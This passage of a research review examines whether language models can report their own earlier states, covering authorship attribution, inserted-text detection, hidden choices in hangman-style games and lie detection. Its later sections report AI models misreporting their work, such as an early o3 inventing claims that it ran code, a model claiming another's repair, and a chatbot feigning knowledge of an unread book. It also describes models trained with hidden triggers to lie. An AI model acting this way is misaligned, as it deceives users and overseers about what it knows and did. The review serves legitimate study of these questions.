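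An experimenter could investigate this by borrowing Lederman and Mahowald's question about another model. The transcript would show a second speaker reading the sentence about the clock and answering "bread", and the experimenter would inject the concept of bread while Claude read the sentence. If Claude then said the other speaker had meant the word, as readily as it says so of itself, it would be checking whether the word fits its cached state, regardless of who wrote it. If the injection affected only Claude's reports about its own words, that would be better evidence that it treats the earlier state as its own. Lindsey leaves open how far models tie such states to the character they are playing, as distinct from other people in the conversation.

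## Whether the model wrote the words itself

Asking a model whether it meant to write "1962" assumes that the model wrote it, which may be uncertain in a long conversation. The model may have only repeated a year the user mentioned first, or another person may have placed the sentence in the model's turn. A model that confuses who wrote what can cite its own guess as something the user told it.

Psychologists call the corresponding ability in people reality monitoring. It is the ability to tell whether you perceived something or imagined it, such as whether you locked the door or only thought about locking it. In Johnson and Raye's influential account, people judge a memory by its qualities. Memories of perceived things tend to have more sensory detail, and memories of imagined things tend to have more traces of the thinking that produced them. People do this well above chance but far from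 perfectly. In experiments with word pairs, they often mistake words they imagined for words they saw. Researchers have linked more serious failures to hallucinations and delusions in schizophrenia.

### Filling in a word or copying it

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave a word-pair task to six open models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. In half the pairs, both words were present and the model copied the second. In the other half, the second word was blank and the model filled in its own. The model then labeled the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

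In the first experiment, the models handled one pair at a time, either in a single reply or over four consecutive turns. All six identified their own words 100 per cent of the time. But they could still see the blank in the question, so they could tell who had supplied the word by re-reading the exchange. A model that favoured the answer "internal" would also get a perfect score on its own words, and most of the models did favour it.

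The models did less well on supplied words. Llama 3.3 70B correctly identified the source of 94 per cent of them in a single reply and all of them over four turns, while Gemma 3 12B was correct for only 48 per cent over four turns. Many errors began when a model miscopied the supplied word. In the single-reply version, Gemma 3 12B wrote a different word 63 per cent of the time. If it then called that word its own, the researchers counted a mistake, even though the model had produced the word. Miscopying doesn't explain all the errors, because over four turns Gemma 3 12B copied most of the words correctly but gave the right source for only 54 per cent of those.

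### The same question after a delay

In the second experiment, the models first worked through 10 or 20 pairs. The researchers then showed them the first word of each pair and asked where the second word had come from. In half of the runs, the models received feedback after every answer.

| Condition | Right about own words | Right about supplied words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
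| Feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models were twice as accurate on supplied words as on their own. This resembles the human habit of mistaking imagined words for seen ones, but much of the gap reflects a general tendency to answer "external". One version of Gemma 3 27B got all its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs. Most of the models had a d' close to zero, so they could hardly tell the two kinds of word apart. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a d' of 2.0 on the lists of ten pairs. Even a perfect run would score only about 2.8, because d' was corrected for the small number of words in each run.

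The delay also differs from one in a human experiment. A person who has put the word list away must rely on memory, but the models' earlier turns, including the blanks, were still in the conversation, so a model could have found the pair and checked. The experiment measures how well a model looks up an earlier exchange from a one-word cue. A low score therefore does not show that the model lacks a trace of having produced the word. Some runs may also have lost part of the text, because Ranjan and colleagues left the context length limit at their software's default.

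A small change would make this a test of trace reading. The model writes the second word in its reply whether it is copying or inventing it, so an experimenter could set up two runs with the same reply and vary only the user's message. The experimenter would then delete the cached entries for that message and keep those for the reply, so that the model had identical words in both runs. If it could still tell whether it had copied or invented the second word, it would have to be using the cached state.

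### What feedback changed

The feedback included whether the model's last answer was right and, during the test, which source was correct. It removed the models' tendency to answer "external" but did not raise their average accuracy.

Individual models changed in opposite directions, which the average doesn't show. On lists of ten pairs, Llama 3.3 70B improved from a d' of 2.0 to 2.3. Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95, which means that it tended to label its own words as supplied and supplied words as its own. Part of that reversal could come from the feedback. The lists had equal numbers of both kinds, so a model that always repeated the previous correct answer would be wrong slightly more often than right. But that would produce a much smaller reversal than the one Ranjan and colleagues found.

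The models' confidence stopped tracking their accuracy after the delay. In the first experiment, they were less confident when they had miscopied a word and when they had named the wrong source. In the second, neither error reliably affected confidence. Within a run, ratings for right and wrong judgments differed by an average of 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Right answers got slightly higher ratings without feedback and slightly lower ones with it. By far the best predictor of a rating was which model gave it, so the ratings mostly reflected each model's habits. This is expected from a model that answers "external" to almost everything, because it has no more reason to be confident when that answer is right than when it is wrong.

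Llama 3.3 70B could tell the words it wrote from the words it was given, so its results need another explanation. With feedback on the shorter lists, its confidence separated right judgments from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.34, meaning it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. That figure combines both kinds of word, and Ranjan and colleagues attribute it to Llama being more confident about one kind than the other. For supplied words alone, its confidence was a better guide to whether it was right with feedback than without. The researchers also suggest that telling a model it was wrong, but not why, may change how confident it is without helping its confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

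### Recognising text without a record of writing it

A model can also be given its own text in a new conversation. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, calls recognising that text "amnesic authorship attribution", because the model cannot recall writing it and has to rely on regularities in the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reviews earlier experiments with conflicting results. Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to recognise their own text, while Davidson and colleagues found that models just chose whichever text they thought best.

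The scoring can mislead here too. *Know Thyself?* (2025) gave ten models texts by all ten and asked each model whether it had written each text. A model that always answered "no" would be right 90 per cent of the time.

*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026), a study of computer code, avoided this problem by using balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to how well a model recognises its own solutions and how well it rejects those of other models. Five models scored between 49 and 58 per cent, close to chance, on three sets of programming problems. They differed much more in how often they claimed authorship. GPT-5 never did so in 1,668 attempts, whereas Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed between 58 and 97 per cent of solutions, depending on the problem set and the real author.

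When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, most favoured the longer and better documented one. GPT-5, which writes long solutions with explanatory notes, was right 82 per cent of the time against Grok, while DeepSeek-V3, which writes short ones, was right only 31 per cent of the time against GPT-5. Barkhordar and Thapa then removed the notes and gave the variables neutral names. GPT-5's score against Grok fell to 45 per cent, although the stripped code still contained enough evidence of its author for a simple trained classifier to identify GPT-5's solution in 94 per cent of pairs.

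Newer models are far better at recognising style in prose. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked models to name the source of a single text. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98 per cent or more of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, usually naming an older model from the same company instead. All three also attributed nearly every text by the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Claude, possibly because Kimi's developer had trained it on Claude's output.

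A model doesn't need to have written a text to recognise its author in this way. Fable 5.2 also named the person behind 55 per cent of some 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 conference, which had never been public. It hadn't written any of them, so it couldn't have relied on a memory of doing so. If it recognises a paragraph as Claude's, it may be using the same skill.

A model may also have an internal clue, because its predictions have lower entropy on its own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that this effect in Llama 3.1 70B was strongest when the model both wrote and read the text in its default role as an assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) connects entropy with reports of authorship. When asked "did you write this?", the model claimed its own text with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 and almost never claimed human text. Across ten personas, its claims of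 authorship fell as the assistant became more uncertain about a persona's text than the persona itself was (r = −0.88). Predictability cannot be the only clue, since the model disclaimed famous passages that it had memorised. In any case, the model can work out this signal from the text and its weights alone, so if it based a report on the signal, it would be recomputing the answer.

### Text that someone else inserted

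In an ordinary conversation, the model's earlier replies are marked as its own. A prefill makes that label false, and Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested whether models detect this. The same tokens always lead to the same internal state, so a model can't detect an inserted sentence that is exactly what it would have written. At best, it can detect that a text is unlike what it would have written, which can also be true of its own text if random sampling picked an unlikely word.

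An experimenter therefore has to know what the model would have written. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, collected 1,527 harmless two-option questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept it only if the model chose the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 652 questions. The topics had to be trivial because a model may reject harmful text no matter who wrote it.

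The researchers then inserted text favouring the option the model did not prefer, either in its reasoning, at the start of its answer, or in a complete earlier reply. After the model had continued, they asked whether it had written all its previous text, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately.

Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing about a third of the inserted reasoning and answer openings, but only 9 per cent of the inserted earlier replies. It never denied writing a conversation that was entirely its own, so its balanced accuracy was 55 to 68 per cent, depending on what was inserted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied writing inserted text more often, including 89 per cent of inserted reasoning, but the comparison is rough because each model had its own set of questions. Four of the eight models almost never denied writing any of the text.

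These figures depend heavily on how the model is questioned. When Wang and colleagues let Opus 4.5 think before answering, it detected about 95 per cent of the inserted reasoning. When they asked only whether it had written every word, without mentioning tampering, it did worse than with the standard question. So the low scores partly reflect a bias against answering "not me".

Opus 4.5 had written these inserted texts in other conversations, where the researchers had asked it to argue for a given option. The expected answer was still "not me", because the model had not produced the text at that point in the conversation. When the researchers had other models reword the texts, the odds that Opus 4.5 would answer "not me" rose nearly fivefold. Rewording had a similar or larger effect on two other Claude models and no effect on Gemini 3 Flash.

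Opus 4.5's explanations also mention style, but they don't reliably show how it decided. When reasoning had been inserted, 97 per cent of its explanations cited the structure of the reply, mainly a visible tag around the reasoning. But published examples of its untampered replies have the same tag, so the tag shouldn't be enough to tell tampered replies from untampered ones.

### Disowning a text and departing from it

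Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the model ended up agreeing with the inserted text. In 32 to 40 per cent of cases, Opus 4.5 either denied writing the text but still agreed with it, or claimed to have written it but abandoned its conclusion.

| Where the text was inserted | Disowned it but went along with it | Claimed it but departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
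| Complete earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

Disowning a text and departing from it don't always go together, because they depend on different things. To disown a text, the model has to detect something foreign in it, mainly in the style. It can depart from the text based on its present preference alone. If it still prefers indie games, it will tend to come back to them, whoever made the case for blockbusters. For Opus 4.5, arguing against its preference multiplied the odds of departure by about 32 but the odds of disowning by only 1.7. Having another model reword the text had almost no effect on departure. Opus 4.5 also departed more often on questions where its preference was steadier, while its rate of disowning stayed the same.

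An opening is probably harder to depart from because the model has to finish a sentence that already favours the other option. After a complete earlier reply, the user asks for a final answer, so the model begins a new reply.

A model that departs from an inserted answer without disowning it can give a false account of the past. In one case, the researchers inserted a reply in which Claude preferred a manicured lawn. Asked for a final answer, Claude switched to a wildflower garden and explained, "My first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued." Claude had given no first answer in that conversation, so the explanation describes a state that never occurred there. Its final answer still correctly reported what it preferred.

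On questions about ethics and AI risk, Opus 4.5 departed from the inserted reasoning in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent on the trivial questions, but its balanced accuracy at identifying the insertions fell from 67 to 53 per cent. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or apologised for overthinking, and almost never suggested that someone else had written the text. A model can therefore have good reasons to retract a statement and still wrongly treat the mistake as its own.

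### Claiming success and noticing hidden tags

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on longer records of work, including attempts to fix bugs in real software. Opus 4.5 reached 80 per cent balanced accuracy on these with one wording of the question, but was near chance on everyday chats. GPT-5.2 did better on the chats, scoring 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent on the software tasks.

Some models seemed to judge authorship by the quality of the work. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini models were more likely to claim successful attempts than failed ones. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and claimed it, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." A model with this bias will look accurate if its own attempts usually succeed and other models' attempts usually fail. Experimenters can check for this by comparing successes only with successes and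 failures only with failures. Claude Opus 4.6 had a different bias and disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successes.

In other cases, the testing software revealed who had written a message. When it reloaded saved conversations, it added tags containing an identifier to messages by GPT-5.2. The models could see these tags, but people viewing the transcript could not. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as evidence that the messages were not its own, saying that it would not insert hidden data into its replies. On about 100 chats, its measured attribution rate was 34 per cent with the tags and 10 per cent without them. On the software tasks, however, removing the tags slightly raised the rate.

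To remove such differences, the researchers gave 14 models the same 198 conversations and replaced one of the assistant's messages with text from another source. The models then estimated the probability that someone had inserted the message. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, while GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.34, well below chance. The conversations came from public collections, so this version tests whether a model can spot a message that stands out from the others, as an outside reader could, rather than whether it recognises its own writing.

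Models rarely mention such a mismatch unless someone asks. When told only to continue the conversation, each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1 per cent of its replies. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the inserted message was about a piece of software. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100 per cent when asked directly, but when asked to continue, it replied to the user's distress and ignored the inserted message.

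## Reports about a choice or a thought that left no record

A user can also ask a model about something it never wrote down. Suppose the user says, "Choose a number from 1 to 10, keep it secret and reply only 'done'." The model replies "done". A few turns later the user asks which number it chose, and the model says "7". Unlike the transcript in the library case, which contained the date 1962, this one has no record of the choice. A researcher therefore has to ask whether the model chose a number at all before asking whether its report is correct.

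### Why the model could not have chosen in secret

Shkolnikov argues that the model had not chosen a number when it said "done", because the same weights and the same tokens always produce the same state, apart from rounding. In 100 runs of the game with the same instruction and the same "done", the model would therefore be in the same state each time. When the user asks for the number, the random draw makes the model say 7 in some runs and 3 in others. If it had secretly chosen 7 in one run and 3 in another, those two runs would have differed before the question, and they did not. By contrast, a person who silently thinks of 7 is in a different mental state from someone who thinks of 3, even if both say "done".

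Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. This is a mistake even if the model always gives its highest-scoring answer, because the model computes that answer only after reading the question. The word "done" isn't evidence of a choice either, because the user asked the model to say it.

The argument holds only if the runs are identical. If the model first wrote "I'll take 7" in hidden reasoning that the product kept, the runs would differ. They would also differ if the model replied "Done!" in one run and "OK, I have one" in another.

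### The game with ten options

Shkolnikov tried the game on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model saw ten numbers, labeled 0 to 9, and an instruction to choose one secretly. The experimenter's software wrote the reply "DONE" and the answers to five later yes-or-no questions for the model, so that the runs could not differ by chance. At six points in the game, the software saved the model's state, asked in a separate branch which option the model had chosen, and recorded the probability of each label.

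The models spread their answers across the ten options. In another version, the instructions included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models gave that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent. When asked for the number instead of its label, both were right in all 160 cases. In a third version, the model picked an option by random draw and the software added the pick to the history. The model's later preference matched its pick in about 99 per cent of branches.

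So the models understood the question and would reveal a secret. But whenever they succeeded, they could re-read the choice in the context, so the experiment does not show whether a model can report a choice that exists only in its cached state. To test that, an experimenter could steer the model towards 7 while it reads the instruction, switch the steering off, and ask for the number later, much as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did with concepts. Steering would change the cached state without changing the words, whereas in the ordinary game the same words always produce the same cached state.

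Shkolnikov also asked the models why they had chosen their option. When the instructions gave both a choice and a reason, for example that the option was even-numbered, the models repeated the reason. When the history contained only a randomly drawn pick, they gave an explanation for that pick. The random draw decided between 3 and 7 in such a run, so the explanation can't be why the model picked one over the other. It might still describe why the model gave 3 a fairly high probability, but the explanation's plausibility is not evidence that it does.

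### A drifting belief or no belief

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had interpreted a similar game differently. One model secretly selects a target from ten numbers or ten entities, such as animals, and a second model tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation into a separate branch and asked the first model there which target it had selected. They then calculated a drift rate, which is the number of times the named target changed divided by the number of turns.

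GPT-4o changed its target on 43 per cent of turns in the number game and 23 per cent in the entity game. Seed-1.6 was the steadiest, at 17 and 11 per cent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a new number on every turn but changed its entity on only 12 per cent. At least 94 per cent of games contained a change. The researchers had turned off random sampling for these models, so chance does not explain the changes. When the models were allowed to reason first, Seed and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed their number more often, while Claude's rate fell to 71 per cent.

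In Luo and colleagues' main illustration, the model's target changes from an Arctic bear to a panda, although every answer it has given fits both animals. They conclude that the model's internal belief drifted while its answers stayed consistent.

Shkolnikov argues that the model never had an original target to drift from. Each time someone asks, the model produces a new answer from a longer conversation, and the added questions change which option ranks highest. Shkolnikov repeated the test with both Luo and colleagues' wording and neutral wordings. The answers changed in a similar way when the game had no established choice, and hardly changed when it had one.

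Part of the disagreement is about the word "belief". Luo and colleagues define the belief state as a probability distribution over the targets. If this means only what the model would say if asked at that moment, they measured it, and it does change. But they also claim that the model abandons a target it had selected, and this requires evidence that the target existed before anyone asked. The later answer can't provide that evidence, because the question helped to produce the answer. A probe on the activations at "done" could provide it, if the probe predicted the later answer and changing what it detected also changed that answer. Shkolnikov accepts that a model could contain such a representation of the target.

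Shkolnikov's argument rules out only a choice that differs between identical runs. A model might still pick the same number every time it reads the same list, and keep it in its cached state. Asvin G. and Lindsey found signs of something similar in Llama, which seemed to store a topic before writing its first word. The spread of answers in Shkolnikov's game makes such a firm choice unlikely there, but the model could still have made one and not used it in its report.

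Luo and colleagues also tried to reduce the drift by training Qwen2.5 14B to keep its answer probabilities close to those it gave when first asked. The drift rate in the number game fell from 37 to 14 per cent, although 95 per cent of games still contained at least one change. They see the training as anchoring the model's goal, but it may instead have taught the model to favour the same option regardless of the questions in between, which would also lower the drift rate.

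### Leaning towards an answer

Suppose a model says "7" in 90 of 100 identical games and "3" in the other ten. It has a strong disposition to say 7, so anyone who knows this can predict its answer fairly well. But its state before the question was the same in all 100 games, so it had not already chosen 7 in some and 3 in others. It could truthfully say "I would probably have said 7" in every game, including those in which it reports having chosen 3.

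*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) offers a way to measure such a lean before the model states its answer. At each point in a reply, the method uses the probabilities the model gives to the possible final answers. The answer onset is the first token at which a program reading the text can tell what the answer is. The commitment time is the first earlier point at which the eventual answer is ahead by a sufficient margin and stays ahead until the onset. The lead is the number of tokens between them:

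lead = answer onset − commitment time

If the eventual answer becomes the front-runner for good at token 40 and appears at token 100, the lead is 60 tokens. In the number game, this kind of measurement could show that the model already favoured 7 when it wrote "done", but not that it had registered 7 as its choice. The measurement at that point would also be the same in every identical run.

### Hangman

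Some tasks require a model to keep a secret for many turns. In hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a model limited to the public conversation cannot host the game properly.

Suppose the board shows four blanks followed by "et", and the player asks for a P. The host must say yes if the secret word is "planet" and no if it is "basket". A model that sees only the conversation is equally likely to say yes in both cases, so it can't always be right in both. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that no such model can guarantee both that the conversation doesn't determine the secret word and that its answers always fit one fixed word.

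The proof assumes that either word could be the secret behind the same conversation. It doesn't cover a model that used "planet" in every game, because that model could work out the word again at each turn, and a player unaware of the habit still couldn't tell what it was. Real models do favour some words. When asked to reveal the secret, GPT-OSS 120B most often said "planet", GPT-OSS 20B "python" and Qwen3 235B "apple". If a model's preference were strong enough, it could play consistently without having stored a word.

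To see how models play in practice, the researchers stopped each game after four turns and continued it in six separate branches. In one branch, the model had to reveal its secret word. In each of the other five, it had to say whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the board. One of these five words was the one it had revealed, and the model passed if it said yes to that word and no to the other four. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness while a trainee doctor asked about symptoms. Each score comes from 50 games.

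| Model | Hangman, no private record | Hangman, reasoning kept | Hangman, private notes | Illness, no private record | Illness, reasoning kept | Illness, private notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% | 2% | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% | 26% | 54% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% | 14% | 82% | 56% |

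A model that answered yes to each word at random, one time in five, would pass about 8 per cent of games (0.2 × 0.8⁴). The hangman scores without a private record are therefore close to guessing. GPT-OSS 120B's 26 per cent on the illness task may partly reflect its tendency to name sarcoidosis, which it could repeat in each branch.

The models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B usually denied every candidate, including the one it named in the other branch. GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words in hangman. Since all the branches continue the same conversation, its reports about a single supposed choice were incompatible.

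The private notes are a short text that the player can't see, with sections for plans, facts and current observations. In the version shown in the table, a separate step rewrites them after each reply. In one game they contained the secret word "puzzle". The notes were usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth of the space needed to keep all the reasoning. Qwen3 32B gained little from them on the illness task, where it strongly tended to reveal the illness too early.

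Baldelli and colleagues also tried four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve material from past conversations. These passed at most 14 per cent of hangman games. The secret word had never appeared in the conversation, so the systems could not retrieve it. The private notes work because they put the word into text, which the model re-reads. The notes make the model's reports reliable without giving it any new access to its earlier internal state.

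### Admitting that there was no word

In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played a few turns of hangman with three commercial chatbots. Each chatbot claimed to have thought of a word, and each answered a question about the letter A. The researchers then asked each one to be completely honest about whether the word was written anywhere the chatbot could see.

GPT-5.1 had shown five blanks and said the word contained no A. It now replied that its claim to be thinking of a word "was role-play, not an actual stored state". Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had placed an A on the board, also said it had no specific word.

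These admissions are weak evidence that the models could monitor their earlier states. They had been told to check the conversation and to admit that they didn't have the word if they couldn't find it there. A model could do this by re-reading the transcript and drawing on general knowledge of how chatbots work. The models had also answered, one turn earlier, as if the word existed.

Gemini 3's confession was partly wrong. In the reasoning summary that the product displayed, Gemini chose "GALAXY" on the first turn. On the second turn, the summary gave the secret word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini told the player that the word had no A. When challenged, it correctly said that no word appeared in the conversation. It also said that it had not been checking the guess against one specific word, but the summary showed that it had used "JUNGLE".

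Once a product removes a model's reasoning, the model may be unable to tell whether it forgot a choice or never made one. Suppose that in one game of hangman it picks "GALAXY" in its reasoning and shows six blanks, and in another it shows six blanks without picking a word. With the reasoning gone, both transcripts show only the blanks, so the model rebuilds the same state from each. It could correctly say "I can't see a word now" in either game, but "I never had a word" would be wrong in the first.

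### Invented accounts of earlier work

Missing reasoning can also lead a model to describe work it did not do. In April 2025 the research group Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run code, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users challenged these claims, it often defended them by inventing more details.

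Transluce suggested several causes, including training that rewards right answers however the model reaches them. Another suggested cause, specific to reasoning models, was that OpenAI's system removed the reasoning from earlier turns. If a user asked how the model had obtained a number, the model had access to the number but not the reasoning that produced it, so it had to report that the reasoning was missing or make up a plausible explanation.

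The removal of the earlier reasoning explains why the model could not check what it had done, but not why it made up an account instead of admitting that it couldn't check. Removal also can't explain false claims made in the same reply as the reasoning, when the model could still see that reasoning. An experimenter could measure the effect of removal by asking the same question about the same answer with and without the earlier reasoning, then comparing how often the model claims an action it didn't take.

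### What current systems keep

In 2025, reasoning from earlier turns was commonly removed, as Transluce described, but OpenAI and Anthropic now let many of their models use it. A current model that picks "GALAXY" in its reasoning may therefore still be able to read the word when the player guesses a letter.

Whether a model can report an earlier choice depends on details the user doesn't see. Switching to another model can hide the reasoning behind the choice, sometimes only temporarily. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning, but Fable can read it again when the conversation switches back to Fable. The ability to report the choice can therefore disappear for a few turns and return. Developers who delete private data from a conversation must also delete all the reasoning that follows it, and the model then continues without that reasoning.

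The model may also never have written the choice down. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that Claude can skip its reasoning when a request is simple, and "choose a number and reply 'done'" is a very simple request. If Claude skips its reasoning, there is no record of the choice to preserve, and Shkolnikov's argument still applies.

Users can't easily check which of these has happened. Anthropic never shows Claude's raw reasoning, only a summary written by a different model, and on many models it hides even the summary by default. A choice could be missing from the summary but present in the full reasoning. Asking Claude to repeat its reasoning may not help either, because several current models might refuse, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model can see the reasoning.

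## Whether the model knew its statement was false

In August 2026, a reader who owned a rare biography tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would admit that it had no access to the book. The book was Derek Winterbottom's *Doctor Fry* (1977), about an English headmaster. It had a print run of 2,000, and the reader found no sign that anyone had digitised it. The reader told the model that they had just finished the chapter on Fry's time teaching at Durham, and asked, "What do you make of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities?"

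Sol found some school cricket records online, called Winterbottom's assessment "slightly generous" and attributed this to the biographer's admiration for Fry. According to the reader, these comments had nothing to do with the text. Sol never mentioned that it didn't have the book, and its answers were similar at every reasoning setting. When the reader added a request for epistemic humility, Sol admitted the problem at one setting and mostly just softened its wording at the others.

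The reader suggested that Sol may be unable to tell what it does not know, or that it may be able to tell but have learned in training to hide this. The test is too small to show which explanation is right, since it used one question about one book, and only the reader checked the answers against the text. The single admission fits both explanations, because a request for humility could lead a model to check what it has access to or to stop hiding what it already knew.

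### Lies and mistakes

Sol made a mistake if it could not tell that it lacked the book, but it misled the reader if it knew. The same distinction applies to any false statement. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) draws it by comparing what a model states with what it believes. A model lies if it states something it does not believe and intends someone to accept it. It is mistaken if its belief does not match the facts.

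Suppose the library opened in 1958.

| The model believed | The model wrote | Was the statement true? | Did it match the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1962 | No | Yes |
| 1958 | 1962 | No | No |
| 1962 | 1958 | Yes | No |
| 1958 | 1958 | Yes | Yes |

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a definition of lying that requires the statement to be false but does not require an intention to deceive. If the correct year is 1958, a model that believes it is 1962 but writes 1958 has not lied under this definition, because its statement is true. A model that favours 1958 but writes 1962 because of random sampling might count as lying.

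If a model knows the facts, any false statement it makes is one it doesn't believe. In a test that contains only such cases, the model can answer "did you lie?" correctly just by checking whether its statement is true. A better test includes honest mistakes that the model can now recognise. For example, if a model sincerely believed the year was 1962 and the user then pasted in the archive caption showing a different year, the model should say that its statement was false but that it did not lie.

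### Finding out what the model believed

To score such reports, an experimenter needs independent evidence of what the model believed earlier. Ren and colleagues give a model a prompt that creates a reason to say something false, for example about whether the US poverty rate was above 5 per cent in 2020. To establish what the model believes, they also ask about the same fact three times without pressure and, for yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record no belief and do not count the statement as a lie. They avoid prompts that claim to contain new evidence, because these could change the belief as well as the statement. On their 1,500 examples, GPT-4o lied 44.5 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.6 per cent.

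The neutral questions show what the model says when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood. It could believe something different under pressure, as with the momentary beliefs that Yang and Jia describe. Cooney and colleagues note that asking a model to play a role may even lead it to sincerely adopt the false belief.

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested models for which the two kinds of evidence disagree. Other researchers had trained these models to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. One version of Qwen2.5 72B got 97 per cent of questions right without the trigger and 6 per cent right with it, so neutral questions would show that it generally knew the facts. But by its own report it believed its false answers, giving them an average probability of 87 per cent of being correct, compared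 with 89 per cent for its correct answers.

A model's written reasoning can provide more direct evidence of whether it knew its statement was false. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might now believe the claim, or have learned to produce the words by reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

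They therefore trained 13 models based on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some of these models believe that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When asked about the user's gender, one of them wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny it, then told the user it had no information.

The researchers had trained the models on this kind of reasoning, so the models could have been reproducing what they had learned to say. To check, the researchers set new tasks in which the hidden belief mattered but nobody asked about it. For example, a French translation of "I was very pleased" has to show whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the intended gender in 78 per cent of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.5 in 60 per cent. A model could complete some of these tasks correctly without using the belief,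 so even a fully consistent model would not reach 100 per cent.

### Probes at the statement and at the question

Cooney and colleagues then tested whether lie detectors worked on these models. One existing probe reads the activations at the statement. Their new probe reads the activations at the token where the model answers yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?" They trained it on conversations about which country a city is in, including some in which the model lied and then denied it, so that the probe would not simply follow the model's reply. For a third detector, they asked the model 50 unrelated questions and used the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no".

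The table gives median scores for lies that a prompt requested and lies that came from training. For both measures, 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe at the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
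| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the new probe has the higher balanced accuracy, but the two probes have the same AUROC. This suggests that they rank lies above honest replies about equally well, and that the difference in accuracy comes mainly from the cut-off for calling a reply a lie. The researchers set each cut-off so that the probe flagged 1 per cent of ordinary replies.

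The two probes also measure different moments. A signal at the later question could come from the model rechecking its statement, so it does not show that the model knew the statement was false when it wrote it. A signal at the statement would be better evidence that the model knew, but the probe there may be missing the relevant information. That probe was also near chance when the researchers prompted a model, rather than training it, to hide what it believed about the user's gender.

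A separate model that read the full transcript, including the reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. Its accuracy would probably be lower in general use, because the researchers had selected for hidden beliefs that were visible in the reasoning.

### Asking the model whether it lied

Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about its own responses. After each one, they sent a message designed to remove the pressure to lie, for instance by taking the model out of its role, and asked about its honesty. GPT-4o's reports matched the researchers' labels in 83.6 per cent of cases, not counting evasive responses.

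GPT-4o could produce that agreement by working out its answer again now that the pressure is gone, comparing the new answer with its earlier statement, and reporting that it had lied whenever the two differed.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) found similar evidence in models that nobody had trained for a lying experiment. Qwen3 models often make false claims about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests they have the knowledge. The researchers chose 90 questions that often led to false answers and asked the models to classify their own responses as true or false. The models did nearly as well at this task as an uncensored model.

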